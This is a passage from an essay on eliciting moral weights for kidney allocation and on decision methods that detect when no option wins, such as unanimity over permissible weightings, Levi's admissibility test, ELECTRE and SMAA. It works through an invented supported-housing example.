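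In the obvious cases, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In the contested cases, they gave it 86 to 88% of the time, on a measure that cannot fall below 50%. Some people were perfectly consistent, while others nearly alternated between answers. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time in all six cases. In the smaller study, which recruited 30 people and analysed 19, only one case turned out to be contested, and people gave their usual answer to it about 90% of the time.

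Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. In the case above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Reversals were more common when the person's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. This pattern would appear if people were picking arbitrarily between options that reasons do not settle, but also if they were indifferent or had a faint preference that they sometimes misjudged. Repeating a question can therefore identify settled preferences, but it cannot show which of these explanations applies to the others.

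Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The comparison slightly disadvantages the single-session models, which had less data than the models of different people because those drew on all of each person's sessions. A simulated respondent who followed one rule perfectly reached only 89%, still well above the 80% for real people.

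This instability is a problem for adaptive questionnaires, in which software chooses each new question to learn as much as possible about the respondent's weights. The most informative questions are close calls, which people also answer least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore warns designers to check how much variation to expect before using the technique.

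### Letting people decline to choose

In all these surveys, respondents had to choose a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people a third option, "flip a coin", and asked 60 others the same 15 questions without it. The first group chose to flip a coin in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, many of the people who wanted a coin toss were leaning one way. The second group, which had to choose, gave the more popular patient 83% of its votes. To match that, about seven in ten of the first group's coin answers would have to go to the same patient. Counting each coin answer as half a vote for each patient, as if people chose the coin only when they had no leaning, gives that patient only 77%. Discarding the coin answers, as if they carried no information, gives 89%.

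McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who differ only in how much they drink, one having three drinks a week and the other four. The great majority of people who must choose give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who are allowed to flip a coin do so. A designer who saw only the forced choices would conclude that one extra drink a week should decide who gets a kidney, which most of the public apparently does not believe.

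Letting people abstain can change the winner of a vote. In a hypothetical example, sixteen people favour X over Y by ten to six when they must choose. When they may abstain, four choose X, five choose Y and seven decline. Whether the group favours X or Y then depends on why the seven declined.

A second study examined why people decline to choose. It analysed 132 people with the coin option and 132 without, each of whom judged 40 random pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers wrote formulas for several possible reasons. People might decline because the two claims are almost equally strong, because both are very strong or both very weak, or because neither patient is ahead on every attribute. The researchers tested which formula best predicted answers they had not used to fit the formulas. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once,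 the "almost equal" formula was best for 29 and the "both very strong" formula for 22. A neural network, which predicts answers without explaining them, was best for 30. The formula based on neither patient being ahead on every attribute was best for nobody.

A conflict between values does not by itself leave a choice underdetermined, so that last result is weak evidence against underdetermination. Every formula also gave each respondent a single fixed set of weights, so none described a person who sees several acceptable ways to weigh the values. With only 20 answers to fit per person, the study would probably have missed such people anyway.

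A "cannot decide" answer stops a survey from recording preferences that people do not have, and it marks the cases that need a further question, but it does not show why somebody could not decide. Language models rarely give this answer, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026). A survey could offer "incommensurable" and "equally good" as separate answers, but Wang doubts that this would work, because telling underdetermination from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual work that he thinks can hardly be expected of a whole population. A small panel of trained experts could do it, but would lack democratic legitimacy.

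He is probably right that respondents would misuse the label, but they may not need it, because a survey can ask about the distinction in ordinary language.

1. *Is there anything else about these patients that would settle it for you?* A yes points to missing facts.
2. *Suppose that A would live a year longer than we told you. Would you now choose A?* A yes suggests that the patients were about equal, and a no suggests that they were not.
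3. *Would somebody who chose the other patient be making a mistake?* A no suggests that the respondent regards both choices as permissible.

The second question, the small-improvement test, can mislead if someone answers no because a year seems too little to notice. The survey should therefore also include a question about whether A with the extra year has a stronger claim than A without it. The wording should be about the strength of the claim, not who should get the kidney, because the example of the three and four drinks suggests that many people would toss a coin even when they see a slight difference. None of the four kidney studies included all of these questions, so Wang's doubt remains untested.

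### Asking people to explain themselves

Interviews reveal reasons that surveys miss. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined they were community members on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees said which attributes mattered and talked through three pairs of patients, two of them from Boerstler and colleagues' contested cases. The group split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on those two cases.

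The interviews showed that people can agree on an attribute but disagree about the value behind it. Most thought time on the waiting list should count. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair for whoever had waited longest to go first. If the hospital later finds a better measure of urgency, people in the first group should want waiting time to count for less, while those who care about fairness should not. A designer whose survey recorded only a weight for "years waited" would not know whether to lower it.

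Half of the interviewees also used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight cannot reproduce. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations" whether one child or two might lose a parent. Several counted waiting time only once it approached five years, after learning that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young. A single-score method that multiplies the number of dependents by a weight makes two children count twice as much as one, which some of these people would reject.

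Most interviewees said that assigning weights was close to what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. One, for example, gave more weight to the transplant's chance of success and less to dependents. Six lacked confidence in some of their decisions. Four changed their minds about an attribute while explaining themselves. One of these four first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

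That interviewee may have corrected a mistake, or may have formed a new preference during the conversation, which is the third of Wang's possibilities. An interviewer can ask which it was, though people do not always know what influenced them, and the questions themselves may sway them. Keswani and colleagues also found that many interviewees confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The two can reasonably differ, since someone may favour a parent in a single case and still oppose a national rule that awards points for having children. Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is.

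### Asking for the weights themselves

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs organ allocation policy in the United States, has conducted large-scale consultations with its community on how much weight to give different values. In December 2018, its board approved the "continuous distribution" framework for all organs. According to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, the framework removes the hard boundaries between patient categories and ranks everybody by points. The points reflect medical urgency, survival after transplant, the patient's biology, access to transplants, and the efficiency of placing the organ.

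The points a patient receives for an attribute depend on both its weight and its rating scale. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* defines a weight as the relative importance of an attribute, and a rating scale as the preference that patients receive within it. Suppose that waiting time carries 20 points out of 100. Each year of waiting adds two points if the scale rises evenly to its maximum at ten years, but only one if it rises evenly to its maximum at twenty. Giving waiting time a weight of 20% therefore doesn't determine how much each year counts.

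The network collects weights using the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time. The kidney exercise ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022 and had 431 participants (OPTN 2022), and a parallel OPTN exercise for the pancreas had 390. OPTN (2023) describes a later exercise for livers. The organisers presented the attributes as patient profiles, which is better than asking about them in the abstract. In the standard version of the method, each answer is a ratio. Someone who says that survival is three times as important as waiting, and waiting twice as important as distance, should also say that survival is six times as important as distance. People seldom give perfectly consistent ratios, so the method calculates the weights that best fit their answers.

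The questionnaire produces the weights that a points system needs, but it assumes that every pair of attributes has a definite ratio of importance, which someone who believes in underdetermination may deny. A participant may think that any ratio from equal importance to three-to-one would be reasonable. The questionnaire accepts only one answer, and the final weights don't show that the participant would have accepted others.

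Still, the network had good reason to ask. Analysts who worked out the weights implicit in the earlier lung policy found that proximity between donor and recipient made up 81% of the score, according to a presentation from Optum Health Education (2022). The later exercise produced very different weights. An institution's past decisions are no more reliable a guide to its values than an individual's, because one factor can come to dominate a rule without anyone having decided that it should.

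The results of the exercises go to a committee, which deliberates, selects scenarios for simulation and drafts a proposal for public comment. Continuous distribution has been in force for lungs since March 2023, according to the dates in Jiang, Alderete and colleagues' (2026) *An early nationwide analysis on the continuous distribution of lung-involved multiorgan transplantation*. Krynychka and Hartwig's (2026) *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reviews early evidence of its effects. The other organs have taken longer. The network planned to consult on kidney proposals in 2023, but the policy was still in development in September 2025, when Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) published *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*. The pancreas project was also unfinished as of OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2025* (2025).

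Pivo and colleagues give the kidney committee a way to judge a set of weights by its results, which may be easier than saying how many times more important one attribute is than another. They cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 possible policies and highlighted four that balance the objectives differently, but committee members still have to decide which results they want.

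### Whose values count

Unlike survey respondents, members of a deliberating committee can exclude an attribute, hear a reason they had not considered, and sign their names to a decision. Relying on deliberation means assuming that the right people are on the committee and that they change their minds because of good arguments, not because a senior surgeon disagrees. The four kidney studies questioned people individually, so they provide no evidence about group deliberation.

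The weights depend on who is asked. Freedman and colleagues would want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff involved in any real scheme, but they say that medical training does not seem to help anyone judge how much a patient's dependents should count. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different allocation policies. In another study, kidney specialists wanted policy-makers to handle the social considerations.

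In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that deciding which values count, and how much, is a political matter. Chang developed her account of hard choices for one person or authority comparing options. Dobbe and colleagues apply it to groups of stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, who may not even agree on what problem the system should solve. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus. More survey data can reduce the uncertainty, but resolving the indeterminacy requires people to set a standard.

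In their view, developers should not make these choices on other people's behalf. Developers should state whom the system serves and how people can hold it to account, and open channels for objections. This view follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating dissent as feedback. For example, a dialysis patient might drop down the list because the rating scale for waiting time stops rising after ten years. Her complaint could expose a fault that hundreds of questionnaires had missed because nobody had asked about the shape of the scale.

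Dobbe and colleagues recast hard choices as political. This corrects the idea that the right weights already exist in public opinion and only need measuring, but it risks confusing underdetermination with disagreement. A committee may split because half its members have misunderstood the prognosis for skin cancer, and the reasons may well settle the matter once a doctor explains it. Another committee may agree unanimously that either of two weightings would be reasonable, so the choice between them is underdetermined even though nobody disagrees. Both committees need a legitimate procedure, but only the first needs a doctor to correct a factual mistake.

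### From answers to a range of weightings

If several weightings are permissible, the designer should look for the limits of the permissible range rather than a single best estimate. A firm judgement about a pair of patients provides one limit. For a judgement to count as firm, the people who make it should reach it again on different days, still hold it after trying to explain it, and think that the opposite judgement would be a mistake.

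Suppose only two values matter, years of life gained and years waited, and let *r* be the number of years of life gained that count as much as one year of waiting. The committee is firm about two cases.

- A patient who would gain five more years should come before one who has waited a single year longer. So *r* is less than 5.
- A patient who has waited six years longer should come before one who would gain three more years. So 6*r* is greater than 3, and *r* is more than 0.5.

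The permissible values of *r* so far run from 0.5 to 5. If one patient would gain ten more years than another, who has waited four years longer, the first ranks higher when *r* is below 2.5 and the second when it is above, so the committee's firm judgements do not settle this case. The midpoint of the range, 2.75, would put the second patient first, but nobody's judgement supports that number in particular. If some members use thresholds, the range must also include scales of different shapes, because no single value of *r* can represent a rule that ignores waiting until the fifth year.

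The committee should then try to narrow the range by argument. A member who wants to rule out values above 4 has to explain what is wrong with them. The remaining range is a provisional estimate of what reason permits, and the committee should reconsider it when someone offers a new argument.

Surveying the population is much easier, but the spread of its answers can differ from the range of permissible weights in several ways. Some answers are not permissible. Nearly all of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees ruled out race as a consideration, and if a few respondents in a larger survey gave it some weight, their answers would not make that weight acceptable. Part of the spread is also noise, since the same people answer contested cases differently on different days. The spread can also be too narrow. A sample of healthy people might all give waiting time a low weight because none of them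 has been on dialysis, even though a much higher weight is also permissible. Wang describes the extreme case, in which all the experts agree, with certainty, that several weightings are permissible, so their opinions have no spread even though the range is wide.

Percentages can cause the same confusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz measure how close one option is to being better by counting permissible orderings, not people. In Boerstler and colleagues' contested case, 53% of the answers favoured patient A, but this does not show that about half of the permissible weightings do. If even a few well-informed people hold a weighting after discussion and can defend it against objections, that is some evidence that it is permissible.

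## Detecting that no option wins

Once a committee has agreed on a range of permissible weightings, software has to turn the range into a verdict on a particular choice. Consider an invented case. A council has one free flat in supported housing, where staff help tenants with difficulties such as mental illness or addiction, and four people have applied. The council scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on need (how badly off the person would be without the flat) and on expected benefit (how much the flat and its staff would improve the person's life). If the weight on need is *w*, the weight on benefit is 1 − *w*, and an applicant's total is

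*w* × need + (1 − *w*) × benefit.

The council's committee has concluded that any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible.

| Applicant | Need | Benefit | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.525 | 0.46 |

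Applicant A ranks first if need counts for more, and applicant B ranks first if it counts for less. The committee considers both weightings reasonable, so the software should report that neither applicant wins, which most existing methods cannot do.

### What the usual methods report

A single-score method requires the council to fix one weight. At 0.49 the flat goes to B and at 0.51 it goes to A, although nobody on the committee could say why 0.51 is a better weight than 0.49. At exactly 0.5 both applicants total 0.65 and the software reports a tie, which is also wrong. If a new assessment raises A's need from 0.90 to 0.92, A's total at 0.5 rises to 0.66 and the software gives A the flat, even though B still leads by 0.68 to 0.61 when *w* is 0.4.

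A better weight would not help. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the objective function, the formula whose value a machine-learning system learns to maximise or minimise. It reduces each option to one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It therefore cannot represent underdetermination, in which neither A nor B is better, even after A is slightly improved. B's number would have to equal both A's number and the higher number of the improved A, which is impossible.

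Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. He thinks, for example, that some rival definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one. His argument counts against any system with a single objective function, but a program can calculate several.

Few designers build systems that detect when no option wins. Wang describes how the planning software in automated cars adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible moral judgement about risk. Training a language model to follow a written list of principles has the same problem, because the training combines the objectives into one reward.

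A Pareto filter uses no weights. It removes an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on one. It therefore removes C, who scores lower than both A and B on need and benefit, but keeps D, who has the highest benefit score. Yet D scores only 0.05 higher than B on benefit and 0.30 lower on need, so D ranks above B only if a point of benefit is worth more than six points of need. No permissible weighting comes close to that, so D should not get the flat.

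The filter also returns the same Pareto-optimal applicants, A, B and D, whichever weights the committee considers permissible. If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, A and B would be equally good. If the permissible weights ran from 0.52 to 0.6, A would be better than B. With the actual range, neither is better and they are not equally good.

Wang does not consider this a fault in the filter, which is normally used to remove bad options before somebody chooses. He cites a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of liver allocation policies and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and distances travelled under each. They showed which policies were worse than some alternative on every count and left the choice among the rest to policy-makers. Wang objects that no later step in the standard methods separates underdetermined choices from the others.

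Some systems give each action a probability, and an even split might seem to reveal an underdetermined choice. Entropy measures how even the split is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

For two options, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 10/90 split has about 0.47 bits. Wang objects that ignorance and equality also produce even splits. Suppose a program gives A and B 50% each, so that the entropy is 1 bit. This could happen in three different situations. If the program lacks A's medical report, the council should ask for it. If A and B have identical scores, the council can toss a coin. If they have the scores in the table, no report will settle the matter, and a coin toss would need its own justification.

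Low entropy can mislead too. A program trained on the decisions of officials who always put need first would give A a probability of nearly 100%. Its entropy would be close to zero, although B is just as defensible.

### Scoring under every permissible weighting

Wang's alternative relies on definitions from Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. One option is better than another only if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two are equally good only if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. Otherwise the choice is underdetermined, or "incommensurable" in their terms.

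Wang imagines a system with an ensemble, or collection, of scoring models, each with slightly different but permissible weights. Engineers usually combine an ensemble's outputs by a vote, but Wang requires all the models to agree.

1. Score every option under every permissible weighting.
2. If the same option has the highest total under all of them, report it as the winner.
3. If the leading options have equal totals under all of them, report that these options are equally good.
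4. Otherwise, report that no option wins.

Across the permissible range, A's total rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and B's falls from 0.68 to 0.62. B ranks first at the start of the range and A at the end, so neither wins. D always scores below B, and C is always last.

The result passes the small-improvement test. Raising A's need to 0.92 does not change the verdict, because B still leads at the lower end of the range. Even the maximum need score of 1 would give A only 0.64 there, against B's 0.68. But if a new support worker raised A's expected benefit from 0.40 to 0.55, A would win, leading by 0.69 to 0.68 at the lower end and by 0.76 to 0.62 at the upper end. The software can show the council that a realistic change in the support on offer would settle the choice, but that further evidence of A's need would not.

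With weighted sums, A's lead over B changes linearly with *w*, so if A leads at both ends of the range, it leads throughout. With more than two values, the software can compare the two options at the corners of the permitted region. This shortcut fails when the permissible rules include thresholds, as some kidney interviewees' rules did, and the software then has to test each rule separately.

Once the committee accepts a range of weights, the software can report two applicants as equally good only if they have the same need and benefit scores. Applicants with different scores can tie at one value of *w*, as A and B do at 0.5, but not at more than one. This is plausible for applicants whose claims differ in kind, but the committee should realise that it follows from accepting a range.

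A tie at the edge of the range needs separate treatment. If the permissible weights ran from exactly 0.5 to 0.6, A would tie with B at one end and lead everywhere else. Under the strict definitions, A would not be better, because it does not rank higher in every ordering. Yet no permissible weighting favours B, so the council could never go wrong by choosing A. The software should report this as "A is never behind", because "no option wins" would wrongly suggest that some permissible weighting favours B.

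Why insist on unanimity when 95% of the permissible weightings favour one option? Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that if one option is better, people ought to prefer it, and that is false if even one permissible ordering puts the other first. Majorities can also go round in a circle. Suppose there are three permissible orderings of four options, from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

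Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. Software with a two-thirds rule would report each of these steps as an improvement, but all three orderings put 1 above 4, so the steps lead in a circle. A stricter threshold still allows circles, but they need more options. By the same construction, a rule that requires 99% agreement can produce a circle once there are 101 options. A unanimity rule cannot produce one if each ordering is itself free of circles.

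The method is compatible with more than one philosophical explanation of underdetermined choices. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that people who attribute them to vagueness could treat the same orderings as Broome's sharpenings of "better". Someone who thinks there is one correct but unknown weight could treat the range as the values that nobody has yet ruled out. The program would run the same calculation in each case, but the council would have to describe the result differently.

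Wang distinguishes his method from robust optimisation, which also considers many possible weights. Robust optimisation assumes that a correct weighting exists but the designer doesn't know it. It usually aims for the best result in the worst case, so it would give the flat to B, whose lowest total (0.62) is higher than A's (0.60). But the 0.62 comes from a weighting that favours need and the 0.60 from one that favours benefit. If both weightings are permissible, it is hard to see why the difference between these totals should decide who gets a home.

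Wang presents his proposal as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. He expects it to be slower and use more resources than a single score. The delay could matter in a car, which must choose a path many times a second, but it hardly matters when a council allocates a flat.

### Partial orderings and compromise candidates

Reporting only "no winner" leaves out much of what the calculation shows. The four applicants make six pairs. The Pareto filter ranks two of them, placing A and B above C. Over the permissible range, A and B also score above D, and D scores above C, so the method ranks every pair except A and B.

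An ordering with gaps like this is a partial ordering. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that an inquiry can properly end with one. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats. A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as possible and still be unable to rank the two, but he can be sure that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria.

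Sen calls incompleteness "assertive" when it survives all the reasoning available and "tentative" when further facts or thought might remove it. The calculation gives the same result in both cases. If the committee ran out of time before anyone could argue against weights below 0.5, the lack of a verdict on the flat is only tentative, and another meeting might settle it. Software therefore needs a record of how the committee reached its range of weights before it can describe the choice as underdetermined.

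The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test. His book *Hard Choices* (Levi (1986)) rejects the assumption that a person always has a single ranking of values, and argues that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. An option is admissible if it ranks first under at least one permissible valuation. A and B pass this test, and D fails. Levi's test and Sen's treat compromises differently.

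Suppose a fifth applicant, E, has a need of 0.65 and a benefit of 0.60. At *w* = 0.4, E totals 0.62, behind B but ahead of A, and at *w* = 0.6, E totals 0.63, behind A but ahead of B. No single applicant beats E at every permissible weight, so E is maximal. But E never comes first, even in the middle of the range, where E totals 0.625 and both A and B total 0.65.

*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) discusses a case with the same structure. George wants to continue the Iraq War, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. They agree about how good each outcome would be but not about its probability, and Levi treats conflicts of value in a similar way. If each man places phased withdrawal less than halfway from his worst option to his best, it is "second worst", and no average of their valuations puts it first. Levi therefore considers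 it forbidden and criticises Sen's standard for allowing it.

E is second worst in this sense. At one end of the range of weights, E's total is a quarter of the way from the worst to the best of the totals for A, B and E, and at the other end it is an eighth of the way. The council could not defend giving E the flat with any weight it considers permissible, because at each of them another applicant has a higher total. Levi's test is the better one for this kind of system, as long as the permissible rules are complete. A committee member may think that an applicant with no serious weakness on either value deserves extra credit. A weighted sum cannot express that view, so if the view is reasonable, the committee should add a rule that does.

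If E's scores were 0.70 and 0.65, E would still come second at both ends of the range but would come first between about 0.43 and 0.56. Whether E is then admissible depends on whether those middle weights are permissible. Suppose one expert defends 0.4, another defends 0.6, and nobody has considered any other weight. Wang's simplest ensemble would contain two models, and E would not come first under either. Levi holds that averages of permissible valuations should normally count as permissible too, because leaving them out excludes more than the parties have agreed to exclude. Some decision theorists reject this requirement, but it seems right for the flat, because it would be strange if 0.4 and 0.6 were both reasonable weights for need and 0.5 were not.

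Levi also points out that an option's admissibility depends strongly on which other options are available. If the choice is only between E (with the original scores) and A, each comes first under some permissible weight. The same is true of E and B. E becomes inadmissible only when A and B are both on the list. Software that compares applicants two at a time would therefore fail to detect that E is inadmissible, and any software has to repeat the whole calculation if A or B withdraws.

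### Outranking and acceptability shares

In the 1960s, Bernard Roy began to develop ELECTRE, a French family of decision-analysis methods that allow for incomparable options. Analysts use these methods to test whether there is enough support for the claim that one option is at least as good as another. If there is, the first "outranks" the second. Two options are incomparable if neither outranks the other.

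Suppose the council gives need and benefit half the weight each, requires support from 60% of the weight, and ignores differences smaller than 0.1. Neither A nor B outranks the other, because each has support from only 50% of the weight, A on need and B on benefit. B outranks D, because B is far ahead on need and D's lead of 0.05 on benefit is too small to count. With these settings, ELECTRE and the unanimity method agree about A, B and D's claims to the flat.

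The two methods give different results when A's expected benefit rises to 0.55. The unanimity method makes A the winner. In ELECTRE, A is still clearly behind B on benefit, so it has the support of only half the weight. ELECTRE's weights work like votes, so once a difference is large enough to count, its exact size doesn't affect the support. Some versions also include a veto, which does depend on size. If need carried 70% of the weight, A would outrank B. But if the council had ruled that nobody can outrank an applicant who is more than, say, 0.2 ahead on any value, B's lead of 0.25 on benefit would prevent that.

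A veto suits people who think a severe loss on one value can block a verdict however much the other values gain. But an "incomparable" result in ELECTRE depends on the thresholds the designer chose and can arise from a single set of weights, so it does not show that reason permits more than one weighting. The council would have to justify the 60%, the 0.1 and the 0.2 separately.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced in 1998, is closer to the unanimity method. The software draws thousands of weights at random from the permitted range and records how often each option comes first. If every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, A and B each come first half the time. When A's need rises to 0.92, its share rises to 56%, but there is still no winner. If the committee had excluded no weights, A would have 50%, B 36% and D 14%.

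These shares resemble the degrees that Hájek and Rabinowicz use to measure how close one option is to being better than another. A council can see from them that a choice is nearly settled, which it couldn't see from "no winner" alone. But the shares depend on how somebody spreads the probability over the range. The committee could also express the permissible weights as a ratio, with need counting for between two-thirds and one and a half times as much as benefit. If every ratio in that interval is equally likely, A comes first 60% of the time. If the committee expresses the same judgement as the importance of benefit relative to need, the interval is the same, but B comes first 60% of the time.

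Hájek and Rabinowicz let more reasonable permissible orderings count for more. They would choose how much each ordering counts to fit judgements that people already hold about the options, and they warn against treating the exact figures as real. Their degrees therefore cannot supply an independent reason to favour A. A share of 100% is different, because an option that comes first at every permissible weight does so however anyone spreads the probability across those weights.

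### Who sets the limits

The verdict on the flat depends on the range. If the committee raised the lower limit from 0.4 to 0.52, A would win, by 0.66 to 0.64 at the new limit and by more above it. If it instead kept the lower limit and reduced the upper limit to 0.48, B would win. So whoever sets the limits can decide who gets the flat while appearing only to describe what is reasonable.

The people who answer for the council's housing policy should set the limits, using the same sort of firm judgements and argument that can narrow a range of kidney weights. A software supplier has no authority to set them through default settings. The committee should also fix the limits before it sees the applicants, since a member who knows that A needs a lower limit above 0.5 may find arguments for one. A later change may be justified, but the council should record the reason and check how the change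 would have affected earlier cases.

A committee can also miss a real winner by making the range too wide, which it may be tempted to do to avoid offending anyone by excluding an option. If the lower limit fell below one-seventh (about 0.14), D would come first at the lowest weights and return to the list of candidates. If every weight from 0 to 1 were permitted, one applicant would be sure to beat another only by being better on both values, which is little more than the Pareto filter. The single-score method is the opposite extreme because it permits only one weight, and with a range that is too narrow, the committee will name a winner when there isn't one.

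A more serious objection is that limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are as arbitrary as a single weight of 0.5, so the range seems to have moved the false precision to its limits instead of removing it. Nobody can explain why 0.40 is permissible and 0.39 is not. The difference matters for some pairs, since A's lead over D disappears just below 0.392.

This is partly true, but the consequences are milder than with a single weight, where a tiny change near 0.5 takes the flat from A and gives it to B. A tiny change in a limit can only turn "A is better" into "neither is better", or the reverse. It also matters only for pairs whose ranking reverses near that limit. The ranking of A and B reverses at 0.5, so moving the lower limit from 0.38 to 0.42 doesn't affect their result.

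Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that the boundary of the permissible orderings may be vague, so whether a pair is underdetermined can depend on where the boundary is drawn. A council could represent this with two ranges. For example, the committee might be confident that weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are permissible and that weights outside 0.35 to 0.65 are not, but unsure about the rest.

- A and B each come first somewhere in the inner range, so the choice between them is clearly underdetermined.
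- B beats D throughout the outer range, so B is clearly better than D.
- A beats D throughout the inner range, but D leads at 0.35, so it is unclear whether A is better than D or the pair is underdetermined.

The two ranges also have sharp limits, and adding a third range would not remove the problem. But the software can report how far a limit would have to move to change the verdict. D becomes a contender again only if the lower limit falls from 0.40 to 0.14, so the council can exclude D with confidence, even though A's own lead over D is fragile.

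### When the scores are the problem

Every weighting in the range uses the same scores for need and benefit. If those scores are misleading, all the totals can favour the same applicant and still be wrong. A score may rest on inaccurate information, such as an out-of-date medical report, but it can also mislead when every fact behind it is correct.

One cause is the common practice of giving the highest applicant in the current group a 1, the lowest a 0, and the others proportionate scores in between. If the council rescaled its four applicants this way, A's need would become 1 and B's benefit about 0.91. A and B would still each lead somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so there would still be no winner. Suppose that C, who had no chance of the flat, then withdraws. A becomes the applicant with the lowest benefit, and A's benefit score falls from 0.18 to 0. B now leads by 0.70 to 0.40 at one end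 of the range and by 0.61 to 0.60 at the other. B becomes the software's winner, although nothing about A or B has changed. To prevent this, the council should define in advance what a 0 and a 1 mean, for example by describing the circumstances of a person who would get each score.

Rescaling also changes what a weight means, as the rating scales for kidney patients do, so the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would no longer express the committee's judgement.

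Moral choices can also be hidden inside a score. A's expected benefit of 0.40 might combine the chance of keeping the tenancy with the likely improvement in health. If somebody gave these two parts fixed weights, the council has a single-score method inside its unanimity method. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that there may be several permissible ways to assess an option on one criterion, as well as several ways to weigh the criteria. If another reasonable combination raises A's benefit to 0.55 and leaves the other applicants' scores unchanged, the verdict changes from "no winner" to "A wins". The software should then vary the weights within the benefit score as well, and require the same winner under all the combinations.

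A measure can also be a poor stand-in for the value. If the council measures need by counting visits to hospitals and shelters, someone who sleeps rough and avoids both will score low. No weight on need can correct this, and a higher weight would put that person further behind.

Finally, some values concern how goods are distributed overall rather than who gets any particular one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves this for a simple kind of equality. Two people would benefit equally from either of two goods. An egalitarian prefers a rule that gives each person one good over a rule that gives both to the same person. But a question about a single good cannot reveal this preference, because considered alone, it is equally good to give it to either person. A council that cares about spreading its flats fairly across neighbourhoods could have the same difficulty.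 If its committee only answers questions about one flat at a time, that concern will not show up in the scores or in the range of weights.

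## Deciding what the system should do without a verdict

The council's software has ruled out applicants C and D and found that neither A nor B has the stronger claim to the flat. The council still has to give the flat to somebody. The software could now do any of the following:

- abstain, which means making no recommendation on this choice
- hand over a shortlist of A and B to a housing officer or committee
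- recommend one of them and disclose the weighting that puts that applicant first
- draw lots between them
- apply a rule that the council fixed in advance for such cases.

### Leaving the choice to a person

Abstention never overstates what the reasons show, and it leaves the whole choice with the user, but it discards most of the calculation. A committee that reads only "no recommendation" has to start again with four applicants, and may choose D, whom no permissible weighting puts first. The committee also cannot tell whether the reasons permit choosing either of two applicants or a medical report is missing. A shortlist with a short explanation avoids both problems, so bare abstention is better mainly when the scores themselves are in doubt, for example because need was measured by hospital visits.

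The best-known proposal for handing choices over to people is Chang's. *Human in the Loop!* rejects calls to restrict machines to informing people, because banking algorithms have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage. Chang wants machines that make choices to recognise "hard" ones, meaning choices between options on a par. In a hard choice, a machine should "halt its processing and await human input" (quoted in Wang). The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that she treats parity as a fourth output beside "better", "worse" and "equally good", and that a person who commits to an option overrides the AI.

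*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's one-year project to develop such systems using simplified models. In recruitment, the software would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most in the situation, and its answer would affect both the appointment and how the algorithm works afterwards. The team is also prototyping an app that takes people through the values at stake in their own hard choices and asks what they might commit to. The faculty's description gives no results.

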